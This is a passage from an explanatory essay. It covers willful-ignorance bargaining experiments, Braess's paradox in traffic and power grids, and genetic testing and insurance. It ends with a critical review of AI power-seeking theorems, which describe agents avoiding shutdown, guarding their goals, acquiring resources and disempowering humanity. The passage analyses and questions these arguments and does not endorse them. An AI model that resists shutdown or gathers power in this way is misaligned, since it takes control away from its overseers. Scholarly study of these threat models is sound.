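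In one version, the player in David's role decided whether to see his partner's claim, and she learned his decision before making her claim. In a second, he also decided before she made her claim, but she didn't learn his decision. In a third, he decided after she had made her claim. The table shows how often players in David's role refused to look, and what they earned.

| | Refused to look | Average points if he looked | Average points if he refused |
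|---|---|---|---|
| She knew his decision | 71% | 31.2 | 46.3 |
| She didn't know his decision | 18% | 33.7 | 21.4 |
| He decided after her claim | 11% | 34.6 | 25.9 |

As the theory predicts, refusing to look helped a player only when the other player knew about it. If she knew he wouldn't look, about nine in ten players on each side claimed exactly 50. Otherwise, she claimed about 60 on average, and a partner who claimed half without looking often left them both with nothing.

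Most people needed practice to learn this. When David's partner would know, fewer than 40% of players in his role refused to look in the first round, but more than 85% refused by the end. They were more likely to refuse if refusing had paid them well before. When refusing would hurt them, most looked from the start. Taking free information is usually a good habit, so it isn't surprising that they were slow to give it up. In real negotiations, people rarely get 15 attempts at the same problem with full results after each, so they may behave more like the players in the first few rounds.

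Players who looked did much better than the theory predicts. In theory, the other player should claim 99 when she knows he will look, just as Clara should ask for $9. In fact she claimed 63 on average, and greedier claims were risky. In a fourth version, where he always saw her claim, 22% of players in his role responded to a claim of 65 by asking for more than the remaining 35, so both got nothing. When she claimed 80, 70% did so. Because people punish greed even at their own expense, refusing to look was worth about 15 points instead of the predicted 49.

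These averages compare people who chose to look with people who chose not to, and the two groups may differ in other ways. Comparing the versions is fairer because participants didn't choose which one they played. Players in David's role averaged 34.6 points when they had to look and about 42 when they could openly refuse. The other player's average was about 3 points lower when David could refuse, so most of the gain in David's role came from fewer failed deals.

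People don't always learn to make this kind of move. Poulsen and Roos contrast their result with an experiment by Fonseca, Müller and Normann, in which participants ran competing firms and chose when to set their output. Moving early was best whatever the other firm did, but many people waited to see the other firm's output, and the proportion who waited fell only slowly. This may be because it is easier to see why you should refuse to look at a demand than to work out how two firms' outputs determine their profits.

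### Not knowing whether an offer is unfair

A person may also gain from not knowing how an offer affects the other side. *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining* (Conrads and Irlenbusch, 2011) studied this with 592 people in Cologne, who each played once. A proposer offers one of two options, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Option A always pays the proposer more. In half of the cases, it also pays the responder more. In the other half, it pays the proposer €6 and the responder €1, while option B would pay them nearly equal amounts. The responder always knows which case they are in.

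The table shows how often responders accepted the unfair €6/€1 offer.

| | Proposer knew it was unfair | Proposer didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer had no choice about knowing | 11 of 16 (69%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Proposer chose whether to know | 14 of 35 (40%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Proposer chose, but an attempt to find out could fail | 8 of 20 (40%) | 21 of 31 (68%) |

In the last row, attempts to find out failed half the time, so responders couldn't tell whether an ignorant proposer had tried. None of the three differences is significant by itself at the 5% level in a two-sided test, but all three go in the same direction, and together they are unlikely to be due to chance.

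Ignorance gives this advantage because responders resent an offer less if the proposer may not have meant to be unfair. One responder explained that he would have accepted the €1 if the proposer hadn't looked, because chance would then have decided. This mechanism differs from the one in Clara and David's game, since a responder who cared only about money would accept any offer here, whatever the proposer knew.

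When the responder would learn whether the proposer had looked, only 24% of proposers chose not to look. Their expectations were very different from those of the proposers who looked. Of the 23 who didn't look, 19 thought a responder would accept an unfair offer from someone who hadn't looked, and 10 thought a responder would accept one from someone who had. Of the 72 who looked, 26 expected acceptance if the proposer hadn't looked, and 40 expected it if the proposer had.

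Proposers who chose to stay ignorant were right about how responders would react, but they probably didn't earn more by it. A proposer who offered the unfair split without looking could expect 7/12 of €6, or €3.50. One who looked and offered B instead would have given up only a little of the €6, and responders accepted B every time when both sides automatically knew the case. Chosen ignorance paid better than knowingly making an unfair offer, but probably not better than knowingly making a fair one. Ignorance clearly paid when proposers had no choice about it, because responders accepted almost everything.

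Having the option to get information can also backfire. Conrads and Irlenbusch describe an experiment by Poulsen and Tan in which responders stated the smallest offer they would accept. Responders stated higher minimums when proposers could find out the minimum before making an offer. Proposers who looked offered exactly the minimum. About a third didn't look and offered half, but responders couldn't tell who they were and so couldn't adjust to them.

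Not knowing how much there is to divide doesn't help a bargainer. Conrads and Irlenbusch also describe experiments by Roth and Murnighan in which people who knew the total made lower offers to opponents who didn't know it.

### Refusing to know when the other person has no move

A responder can reject an unfair offer, but the recipient in a dictator game must accept whatever the dictator gives. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Kuang, Dana and Weber used a dictator game in 2007 to test whether generous people really care about the result. The dictator chooses A or B, and the game has two equally likely versions. Each cell gives the dictator's payoff, followed by the recipient's.

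| | Interests conflict | Interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| A | $6, $1 | $6, $5 |
| B | $5, $5 | $5, $1 |

When dictators knew that their interests conflicted with the recipient's, only 26% chose A. The other 74% gave up $1 so that the recipient would get $4 more. In another treatment, dictators saw their own payoffs but had to click a button, at no cost, to see the recipient's. *Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game* (Yamamoto and Hashimoto, 2025) reports that 56% clicked it and 63% took the $6.

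Someone who cares about the recipient has a good reason to click. If she doesn't click, A and B each give the recipient $3 on average, so she may as well choose A and take the extra dollar. If she clicks, she can choose B when their interests conflict and A when they agree, so the recipient always gets $5 and she gives up only $0.50 on average. A selfish dictator has no reason to click, since she will take A anyway. But only 26% of informed dictators were selfish, while 44% of those with the button didn't click it. If the two groups were alike, at least 18% of people chose not to learn the payoffs but would have been generous if they had known them.

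This fits the definition of willful ignorance, which is declining easily available information about the effects of one's acts. These dictators refuse free information that would help them do what they would otherwise want to do. Their refusal is still consistent with Good's theorem if they care about what they know as well as about the money, as the reader of the crime novel did. For example, a dictator may feel worse about taking $6 when she knows that the recipient gets $1.

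Many researchers have repeated the experiment. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, collected the rates of ignorance from 14 published articles. The rates range from 16% to 73%, with a median of 44%, the same as in the original experiment. Altogether, 1,492 of 3,332 participants didn't look.

The effect on generosity is usually smaller than in 2007, when the share of selfish choices rose by 37 percentage points. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 treatment effects from such experiments, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. When people could avoid the information, 40% did so on average, and the share of altruistic choices was 15.6 percentage points lower than when people received it automatically. *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries* (Molho, Soraperra and colleagues, 2025) found willful ignorance in an experiment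 with 7,978 people, so it isn't limited to American students.

### Inattention

Some people may not bother to press the button. The fall in generosity can't rule this out, because a dictator who never noticed the button would also take the $6.

In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, Exley and Kessler (2023) ran the experiment alongside control conditions that changed the task as little as possible but removed any reason to protect one's image. Among 6,421 participants, they found that image matters, but much less than one might have expected. In an earlier version with 4,626 participants, 66% to 81% of the avoidance remained in the control conditions. Exley and Kessler found evidence of laziness, inattention, confusion, and a wish to avoid bad news or trade-offs between people. If the same proportions held in the experiments that Vu and colleagues combined, only about 8 to 14 people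 in 100 would be avoiding information to protect their image.

The design of the screen also strongly affects how often people remain ignorant. In a 2014 experiment that Grossman and Hua describe, ignorance was most common when people had to click to see the payoffs, less common when they had to choose between seeing them and not, and least common when they saw them unless they opted out. In a later experiment, ignorance fell substantially when people decided on one screen whether to look and chose an option on the next. Researchers have also found large effects from small changes in wording.

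But inattention doesn't explain everything. Grossman and Hua report that people readily click the button when ignorance would give them no excuse for a selfish choice. People who merely overlooked the button would have no reason to notice it more often in those cases. *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* tests the wish for an excuse against other possible motives and finds evidence for more than one.

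### Self-image and other people's judgment

Several experiments suggest that people who look for an excuse often want it for themselves rather than to show others. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the original result with a double-blind procedure, which prevents even the experimenters from linking a choice to the person who made it. Dictators who knew this had no one to impress, but many still stayed ignorant.

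Theorists can describe such a dictator as two agents. Robbett, Walsh and Matthews (2024), in *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans*, explain that when nobody is watching, it is as if a person has two selves, one of whom later looks back on what the other did. The later self judges what kind of person she is from an imperfect memory of the choice. Taking the $6 suggests that she is selfish if she knew the recipient would get only $1, but this is less clear if she didn't know. Like Odysseus, she limits what she can do or know because of how her later self would respond.

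The comparison with a game is limited because no second person changes what the dictator can earn, and the money on offer is the same whether or not she looks. If she chooses ignorance because of her self-image, the experiments are evidence that people care about what they know, but not that information hurts people through the responses of others, as it hurt Player 2 and the car dealer.

Other people's judgment can have that effect if they can act on it. In *Does Willful Ignorance Deflect Punishment?*, Bartling, Engl and Weber (2013) added a third person who could punish the dictator after seeing the choice and the resulting payoffs. When the outcome was unfair, these observers punished dictators who had stayed ignorant less than those who had looked first, though they also punished staying ignorant in itself to some extent. Similarly, the responders in Cologne accepted unfair offers more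 often when the proposer was ignorant. In both experiments, people responded more harshly to someone who knew the consequences, so a purely selfish dictator or proposer who meant to take the money anyway would have had a reason not to look.

Some of the Cologne proposers may have chosen ignorance for this reason. When responders wouldn't learn whether the proposer had looked, only 4 of 32 proposers (12%) stayed ignorant, half the usual rate. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance.

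Merely being watched seems to matter much less. In the 20-country experiment, Molho and colleagues found that observation by strangers had a negligible effect on generosity. More guilt-prone people responded more strongly to information about the consequences of their choices, which again points to self-image. But the strangers could do little to the people they watched. Molho suggests that being watched might affect people much more when the observers can track their reputation and act on it later, as colleagues, customers and neighbours can.

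## Field evidence from roads and insurance

When a city closes a road and traffic improves, there are usually several possible reasons, so the famous cases are weak evidence for Braess's paradox. Power grids and computer models of cities provide better evidence.

### Rerouted trips and new trips

A road that saves time attracts people who used to take the bus, travel at another hour or stay at home. Planners call this induced traffic, and people often confuse it with Braess's paradox. Braess held the number of trips fixed. Nagurney and Boyce (2005), in *Preface to "On a Paradox of Traffic Planning"*, contrast this assumption with an earlier model, from 1956, where the number of trips depends on how long they take.

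Suppose a trip on a busy road takes 30 minutes. Widening the road cuts this to 20, and new drivers then push it back up to 27. The original drivers still save 3 minutes, rather than 10, and the new ones are people who think the trip is worth 27 minutes but not 30. In Braess's example, by contrast, the same 4,000 people make the same trips and each loses 15 minutes. Veitch Lister, a transport consultancy, adds that new roads attract extra trips when congestion is high, whereas the added link in Braess's example does harm only at intermediate levels of traffic.

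To show that a road was harmful in Braess's sense, a city would need evidence that closing it made the same trips faster by changing the routes drivers took. If traffic sped up because some people gave up driving, those people may have lost more than the others gained.

### Three famous closures

The oldest case is from Stuttgart in the 1960s. *Hierarchical Traffic Networks* repeats J. D. Murchland's 1970 account, in which the city invested heavily in its central roads but traffic did not improve until it closed a cross-street. In the version on a university web page, the Virtual Center for Supernetworks' *The Braess Paradox*, a new road made traffic worse, and traffic improved only after the city tore the road up. Neither version includes travel times. In Murchland's, traffic only failed to improve, and closing a cross-street can help because cars on the main road no longer have to stop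 for it. The story seems to go back to a 1969 book by Walter Knödel, whose seminar two years earlier had prompted Braess to write his paper.

On Earth Day in 1990, New York's transportation commissioner closed 42nd Street. Tittel's *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem* recounts that people expected chaos because the street always seemed to be congested. Traffic flowed better than usual, according to Science Norway's *Closing a road can reduce traffic*. But it was hardly a normal day for traffic, since Earth Day fell on a Sunday that year and the Los Angeles Times' *200 Million Worldwide Pay Respect to Earth* (1990) reported a rally of more than a million people in Central Park. Anyone who had heard the predictions also had a good reason to leave the car at home. And one day is a short time for drivers to settle into new routes, given that groups in the laboratory took dozens of rounds to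 do so.

Starting in 2003, Seoul permanently removed the six-lane Cheonggyecheon highway and replaced it with a five-mile park. Scientific American's *Removing Roads and Traffic Lights Speeds Urban Travel* reports that traffic flow improved, which surprised many transport professionals, and quotes Anna Nagurney, who studies networks, as saying, "It was like an inverse of Braess's paradox." *On the Braess Paradox with Nonlinear Dynamics and Control Theory* (2017), a mathematical paper, cites the article.

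However, Seoul also improved its buses at about the same time. Velobot-wiki's anonymous web page *Braess's Paradox*, which cites a landscape organisation's case study, says the highway had carried about 169,000 vehicles a day, and that bus use then rose by 15.1% and subway use by 3.3%. If these second-hand figures are right, some drivers probably switched to public transport, and traffic may have sped up because there were fewer cars.

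All three stories are evidence that a city can close a busy road without gridlock, but none shows that the same trips got faster.

### Broadway and a comparison area

New York collected much better data in 2009, when it closed Broadway to cars at Times Square and Herald Square. Nagurney (2010) describes this closure, too, as the reverse of Braess's paradox. The New York City Department of Transportation's *Green Light for Midtown Evaluation Report* (2010) uses GPS records from about two million taxi trips. It compares the area around Broadway with East Midtown, where the project closed no major roads. The table gives the change in average weekday speed between the autumns of 2008 and 2009.

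| Direction of trip | Around Broadway | East Midtown | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | +17% | +8% | +9 |
| South | −2% | +3% | −5 |
| East | +5% | +2% | +3 |
| West | +9% | +7% | +2 |
| All trips | +7% | +5% | +2 |

Taxis sped up by 7% after the closure, but there was a recession, and they also sped up by 5% in East Midtown, the comparison area. The remaining 2 points would save a passenger less than half a minute on a two-mile trip. Survey teams who drove the streets with a stopwatch found that northbound trips were 5% faster after the closure, southbound trips were unchanged, and crosstown trips took 13% longer, although the teams compared spring with autumn and covered only some of the crosstown streets. The department warns that most of the changes due to the project are smaller than ordinary day-to-day variation.

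Total traffic in Midtown hardly changed, so signal timing is a more obvious explanation than a fall in the number of trips. Broadway cuts diagonally across the avenues, and removing it from the junction at Herald Square let the city give Sixth Avenue 66% more green time. The department credits this junction with the large northbound gain. Closing a road therefore helped some drivers, but probably by simplifying junctions rather than by keeping people off a tempting shortcut.

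### Closing streets in a model

A computer model can hold the number of trips and the traffic signals fixed. Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, modelled the main roads of three cities. They used Google Maps to measure road lengths and count lanes, and estimated delays with a version of a standard engineering formula. In their version, driving along a road takes 20% longer at full capacity than when the road is empty, and more than twice as long as on the empty road at 20% over capacity. They simulated traffic between two points in each city, found the equilibrium, then closed one street at a time.

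| City | Trip | Cars per hour | Street segments | Segments whose closure cut delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Harvard Square to Boston Common | 10,000 | 246 | 6 |
| London | Borough to Farringdon | 10,000 | 217 | 7 |
| New York | Washington Market Park to Queens Midtown Tunnel | 18,000 | 319 | 12 |

These segments are harmful in Braess's sense, because the same cars make the same trip whether the segments are open or closed. They make up between 2% and 4% of the segments in each city. For most of the others, closure made delays worse.

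But this table alone doesn't justify closing a street. Real drivers have thousands of starting points and destinations, and Youn and colleagues note that another pair of endpoints could change which streets are harmful. A street that slows the trip from Harvard Square may be essential to other drivers. For Boston, Youn and colleagues also chose the traffic volume at which drivers' own route choices waste the most time, when travel takes about 30% longer than it would under the best assignment of routes. SSTI's *New study finds that road closures can alleviate congestion in dense urban areas* (2019) describes a similar result in downtown Winnipeg's street network, where blocking selected streets reduced total travel time.

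Transport modellers seem to encounter the paradox less often. Researchers at Norway's Institute of Transport Economics told Science Norway that it had almost never appeared in their simulations. The exception was a plan from the early 1990s to add a lane to Oslo's E18, which would have made trips longer. They had never tested for the paradox by closing streets one by one, so they may have missed some cases. Stefan Flügel, one of the researchers, pointed out that real drivers can get up earlier or take the bus.

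The paradox may be uncommon because of how countries build roads. Braess's wide roads are slow even when empty but never jam, while his narrow roads are quick when empty but jam easily. Real motorways are usually both quicker than local roads and harder to jam. *Hierarchical Traffic Networks* models this by ranking roads in classes. Each step down the ranking multiplies the time on an empty road by one factor and the delay from each extra car by another. If the two factors are equal and greater than 1, the paradox cannot occur on Braess's network at any level of traffic. If each step adds 10% to the empty-road time, and each road's class is drawn at random from ten, at most 1.1% of the resulting networks can have the paradox. This is far below Steinberg and Zangwill's even odds, though both figures depend on how one samples the hypothetical networks.

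### Power lines

Physical laws, not choices, determine how electricity divides among the available lines, but adding or improving a line can still cause problems elsewhere in the grid.

Suppose two power stations each supply 10 units of power and two towns each use 10. Four identical lines form a ring, so that each station has a line to each town. Engineers then improve the line from Station 1 to Town 1, cutting its electrical resistance to a third. In a simplified calculation, the flows change like this:

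| Line | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Station 1 to Town 1 (improved) | 5 | 6 |
| Station 1 to Town 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Station 2 to Town 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Station 2 to Town 2 | 5 | 6 |

Station 1 now sends more to Town 1 and has less left for Town 2, so Station 2 must make up the difference. Station 2's unchanged line to Town 2 now carries 6 units instead of 5. If that line can safely carry only 5.5, the improvement has overloaded it.

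*Understanding Braess' Paradox in power grids* (Schäfer, Pesch and colleagues, 2022) reports this effect in a laboratory grid with four machines. When the researchers upgraded one line, the current fell on a neighbouring line and rose on one farther away. They didn't push any line to failure because that would have destroyed the equipment.

They also simulated planned extensions to the German grid during an hour of very strong wind. A new long-distance line from Emden, on the North Sea coast, to the Ruhr drew so much power towards Emden that it badly overloaded an older line nearby. The grid plan included upgrading the older line, which would avoid the overload if done first. If the upgrade were late, the expensive new line could be useless or even dangerous. Witthaut and Timme (2013) had likewise found in a model that switching on one line raised the highest loads on others (*Nonlocal failures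 in complex supply networks by single link additions*).

Such side effects are common in the simulated German grid. When Schäfer and colleagues doubled the capacity of one line at a time, the current elsewhere usually changed little, and the larger changes were almost evenly split between helpful and harmful. They also note that connecting two sections of a transformer station at Landesbergen played a crucial part in the European blackout of 2006.

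Their definition of the paradox is looser than the one for traffic. They count any added capacity that worsens the network's performance, such as by raising the load on its busiest line, whereas in Braess's example every driver's trip gets longer. Still, the grid confirms what the springs and strings suggested, that the paradox requires a system that settles by its own rule after someone changes it, but not one whose parts think or compete.

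An operator who controls a whole grid and can switch off a new line in time can still return to the old grid, so the single-agent proof applies to that operator. In Germany, though, several companies each control part of the grid. In another of the simulations, planned reinforcements by one company, Amprion, relieved some of its own lines but pushed more power through those of its neighbour Tennet, which had no plans to strengthen them. The new lines harm Tennet, but only Amprion can switch them off.

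### Genetic tests and insurers

Insurance is the natural place to look for evidence of harmful information. Hirshleifer's farmers lose by hearing a forecast before they agree to share the harvest, and a genetic test could hurt people in the same way if insurers see the result before selling them cover.

Huntington's disease is a fatal inherited brain disorder. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and a blood test can settle this years before symptoms appear. There is no cure, but the result would help with decisions about children, work and savings. *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, a response to a 2013 study of people at risk by Emily Oster and colleagues, summarises the study as finding that few people took the test and that those at risk were too optimistic about their health. Oster and colleagues also found that untested people planned their retirement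 much as if they did not have the disease.

Fear of insurers could explain why someone avoids the test, but not why she is optimistic about her risk. A person who stayed untested only to protect her insurance would still put her risk at 50% and plan accordingly. She could also buy the insurance first and take the test afterwards. Oster and colleagues instead propose that people in effect choose what to believe, accepting worse plans in exchange for hope. Like the reader who doesn't want to know how the crime novel ends, such a person is avoiding the news itself, and would do so even if there were no insurers.

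The title of the response points to a different explanation for the optimism, which is that Huntington's can make people less aware of their own symptoms. This may explain some of the optimism among people who are already ill, but it is less useful for explaining why people without symptoms avoid the test.

Rules that restrict insurers also help separate the two fears. In the United States, a 2008 law stops health insurers and employers from using genetic results, but it doesn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. In Britain, treatment doesn't depend on private insurance, and under a 2018 code life insurers can ask for a predictive Huntington's result only for policies above £500,000. Even with these protections, most people at risk in Britain remain untested, so fear of bad news seems to be a larger deterrent than fear of insurers. Insurers may still matter to some Americans,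 since long-term care is the cover that a person with Huntington's is most likely to need.

These laws also make a public test result closer to a secret one, which protects the person tested but shifts the problem to the insurer. In an earlier study from 2010, Oster and colleagues found that people with the Huntington's mutation were up to five times as likely as the general population to own long-term care insurance.

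Suppose 100 people, each with a 50% risk of Huntington's, want cover for care that would cost $200,000. If nobody has taken the test, an insurer can break even by charging each of them $100,000. If everyone has taken it in secret, only the 50 who will fall ill buy the policy, and the insurer has to charge them $200,000, the full cost of their care. Real insurers spread the cost over a population in which roughly one person in 10,000 has Huntington's, so other customers' premiums barely rise. If a test predicted a common disease equally well, it would be much harder to keep the results from insurers without driving up everyone's premiums.

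## The power-seeking theorems and the fixed environment

According to the power-seeking argument, we can predict some of what an AI agent will do without knowing what it wants. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computers and time, so an agent with almost any goal has a reason to acquire them. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would try to improve themselves, and that almost all of them would also protect their goals from change, avoid harm to themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

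The best-known form of the argument is in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He calls an intermediate goal convergent if reaching it would help agents with many different final goals in many different situations. For example, an agent that wants only to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if it stays switched on, keeps that goal and has more computers.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) sets out the longer argument that the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith builds on this idea. Carlsmith argues that people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so, and that agents that share our aims will be much harder to build than agents that only seem to. He also argues that some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people, that humanity will lose all its power to them, and that this will be a catastrophe.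 The power-seeking theorems bear mainly on the claim that such agents will seek power.

Carlsmith attaches a condition to that claim. He writes that an agent with problematic objectives will usually have incentives, "other things equal, to gain and maintain forms of power" (quoted in Tarsney, 2025, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*). Other things were not equal for Row, because Column stopped playing L once he knew she had B.

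### Three rooms and two doors

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) turned the informal argument into mathematics. They use a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state and the agent's action. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to each state. A policy specifies an action for each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less. Turner and colleagues keep the states and probabilities fixed, vary the reward function, and look for actions that are optimal for most goals.

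One of their examples is a robot that can move around three similar rooms. To give the robot a choice, suppose it must pick one of two doors, each of which locks behind it. The left door leads only to room A. The right door leads to a hallway, from which the robot can enter room B or room C. It then stays in whichever room it enters.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure of it, POWER, is the best the agent can do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions:

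POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from state *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward one step later counts relative to a reward now. The factor in front keeps POWER from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

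If each room's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the robot's POWER just inside the left door, where it can reach one room, is 1/2, the average reward for a single room. Just inside the right door, where it can reach two rooms, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards. A robot that could still enter any of the three rooms would have a POWER of 3/4.

These figures depend on which goals we average over. If every robot wanted only to be in room A, the left door would lead to more POWER. To get a result that did not rely on one particular set of goals, Turner and colleagues compared each goal with its permutations, which assign the same rewards to the states in a different order.

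### Pairing the goals

One set of options contains a copy of a second set if swapping the names of some states turns the second set into part of the first. Behind the left door, the robot's only option is to go to A and stay there. If we swap the names of A and B, this becomes going to B and staying there, which is one of the options behind the right door. The right door's options therefore contain a copy of the left door's.

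The proof then pairs goals with one another:

1. Take any reward function for which the left door is strictly better. Room A must have a higher reward than B or C.

2. Swap the rewards for A and B. Room B now has a higher reward than A, so the right door is strictly better.

3. Swapping twice restores the original rewards, so two different reward functions can never become the same one after the swap.

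4. Every permutation that favors the left door thus has its own partner that favors the right door. At least as many permutations favor the right door as the left.

With rewards of 1, 2 and 3, there are six permutations. Each row of the table shows one pair.

| Rewards for A, B, C | Better door | After swapping A and B | Better door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | Left | 2, 3, 1 | Right |
| 3, 1, 2 | Left | 1, 3, 2 | Right |
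| 2, 1, 3 | Right | 1, 2, 3 | Right |

The right door wins four to two. Turner and colleagues prove that a state with more options also has at least as much POWER as one with fewer under most permutations of any set of goals. Here "most" means only that at least as many permutations favor the state with more options as favor the other. Strictly more favor it in at least one case if the larger set of options includes an extra one that is uniquely best for some goal, as it does here.

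A switched-off agent stays in one state permanently. Any other part of the environment where an agent can settle contains a copy of that state, so for most reward functions a patient agent does better by staying on. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him, but if he goes right, he can still reach thousands of futures. Most reward functions therefore favor going right, even though most of them don't resemble the game's scoring.

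Seeking POWER can be a mistake even within the model. In another example, one road leads to a place where the agent can reach three end states, and a second road leads to a place where it can reach only two of them. The first place has more POWER, 3/4 compared with 2/3. But the second road is optimal for two thirds of goals, because the first is a detour for any agent that doesn't want the extra state.

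### How much the counting proves

Turner and colleagues' theorems apply to optimal policies in finite environments, but real agents are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that an agent only has to be retargetable, meaning that changing its settings, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. They also strengthen the counting argument. In the table, we could swap A with C instead of with B, so each goal that favors the left door has two different partners that favor the right. This guarantees a majority of at least two to one, which is the majority in the table.

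Turner and Tadepalli expect better learning algorithms to be more retargetable. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game with treasure scattered over many rooms. An early algorithm, DQN, never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards could make it fetch something from another room. An algorithm that explores well can be redirected to almost anything in the game, and most of those things lie outside the first room.

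Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about real agents by counting permutations. He imagines adding a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, that an agent can enter but never leave. Suppose Dreamland has ten states in which an agent can count sheep, and the only other places to end up are the three rooms. If all thirteen are equally likely to be an agent's favorite, the favorite is in Dreamland ten times out of thirteen, so by the same counting most agents would go there and stay. Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then we could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. Or they could reply that a sensible agent would regard all ten states as much the same, but then the result depends on what agents actually want, and counting states is no longer enough.

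Thorstad also denies that an agent could always easily have had a permuted version of its goal. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible set of values, but it does not follow that he was lucky not to have them. Turner and colleagues partly concede this, noting that designers try to specify good reward functions and that some permutations may be more likely than others.

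These are good objections to treating an AI's goals as a random draw. But even if the goals were random, the theorems would still depend on an assumption about everyone else.

### Power as a set of lotteries

The argument closely follows the single-agent proofs, and this is easier to see in Tarsney's version. He represents an agent's situation as a decision tree. At some points the agent chooses a branch, and at others the branch is random, with probabilities set in advance. Each strategy leads to a lottery, which is a list of final outcomes and their probabilities. In his simplest definition, one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more.

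Tarsney then considers an agent whose utility function we know almost nothing about. We have no reason to expect it to favor one outcome over another, and we can't rule out any pattern of preferences except complete indifference. He proves that such an agent is strictly more likely to choose the position with more power.

Half of the proof repeats the menu proof, since adding lotteries to a set can't make its best member worse. The other half works like the short proof of Blackwell's theorem. For each extra lottery, some utility function ranks it above everything in the original set. The same holds for every utility function close enough to that one, so a randomly chosen agent has some chance of strictly preferring more power and no chance of strictly preferring less.

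Tarsney makes the connection with Good's theorem. Because an agent can ignore free information, getting it never removes a lottery from the set the agent can choose from, and may add some. Survival works similarly if a living agent can do nothing and get the same lottery it would get if it were dead.

All-purpose resources such as money or computing power may enlarge an agent's set of available lotteries in every direction. If they do, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes strictly prefers to have them, and will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get them.

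Many pairs of positions can't be ranked in this way, because each position offers something the other lacks. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves each of the others with a probability of 1/6. An agent that dislikes one outcome and is equally happy with the other three prefers the first position. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

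Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also starts from random desires and finds a more limited tendency. Random desires are as likely to favor one act as the other in a single choice between two, but over a series of choices they favor acts that leave the agent with more choices later. Gallow thinks this differs from a tendency to seek power in any ordinary sense. Thorstad cites Gallow's suggestion that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options, by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

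### Where the other agents are

Pac-Man's ghosts are the nearest thing to other agents in Turner and colleagues' examples. The ghosts are part of the environment, so the probabilities of moving from one state to another include their behavior. Turner and colleagues state that they hold these dynamics fixed as the reward function varies. In Tarsney's trees, another person's choice would likewise have to appear as a chance event with probabilities set in advance.

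Both models therefore rely on the fixed-environment assumption, that the rest of the world follows a rule that does not change with the agent's options, goals or strategy. This assumption allows more than act-state independence does, since the agent's acts can change what happens next, but not the rule that determines it.

Bostrom noticed the problem in the case of information. He observes in a footnote that the standard proof that information never has negative value assumes, among other things, "that agents are not transparent to other agents". The next two examples apply Turner and colleagues' definitions to agents that respond, and are not from any of these papers.

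Suppose the robot can enter room A or room B, and picking up a key would let it enter room C as well. The key raises its POWER from 2/3 to 3/4. Now suppose that a guard can see whether the robot has the key. If it does, he switches it off with probability *p* before it goes anywhere. Being switched off is one state with an average reward of 1/2, so the robot's POWER with the key is

3/4 × (1 − *p*) + 1/2 × *p* = 3/4 − *p*/4.

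This is below 2/3 if *p* is more than 1/3. The calculation probably understates the loss, because it treats being switched off as no worse on average than being in a room, and most tasks require the agent to be running.

The guard doesn't break the fixed-environment assumption, because he responds to the key in the same way whatever the robot wants. We can include his response in the transition probabilities, and the theorem still holds. If he always switches off a robot that takes the key, that robot can reach only one state, while a robot without the key can reach two rooms. The two rooms contain a copy of that single state, so most goals favor leaving the key alone. The robot with the key owns everything the other robot owns, plus the key, but it can do less, so having more things doesn't always mean having more POWER.

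Turner and colleagues go beyond what they prove when they conjecture that patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad objects that they offer no extended argument for this. The conjecture would be wrong in the example of the key. Whether it is wrong for a real AI system depends on what the people around it would do if they saw it gathering resources, which the theorem doesn't address. Turner and colleagues also say they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others.

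One could reply that an ability which makes a guard switch you off isn't really power. Gallow considers a definition of this kind, on which power means being able to pursue your ends without incurring costs. Having more power can then never be bad, because "cost-free abilities are never instrumentally disvaluable", but he points out that this is equally true of cost-free birthday candles. If we instead define power as having more options, the claim that more power is never bad is no longer trivial, but it may be false. More options take more effort to think about and can cause resentment and competition, of which the guard is an extreme case.

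### Responding to what an agent wants

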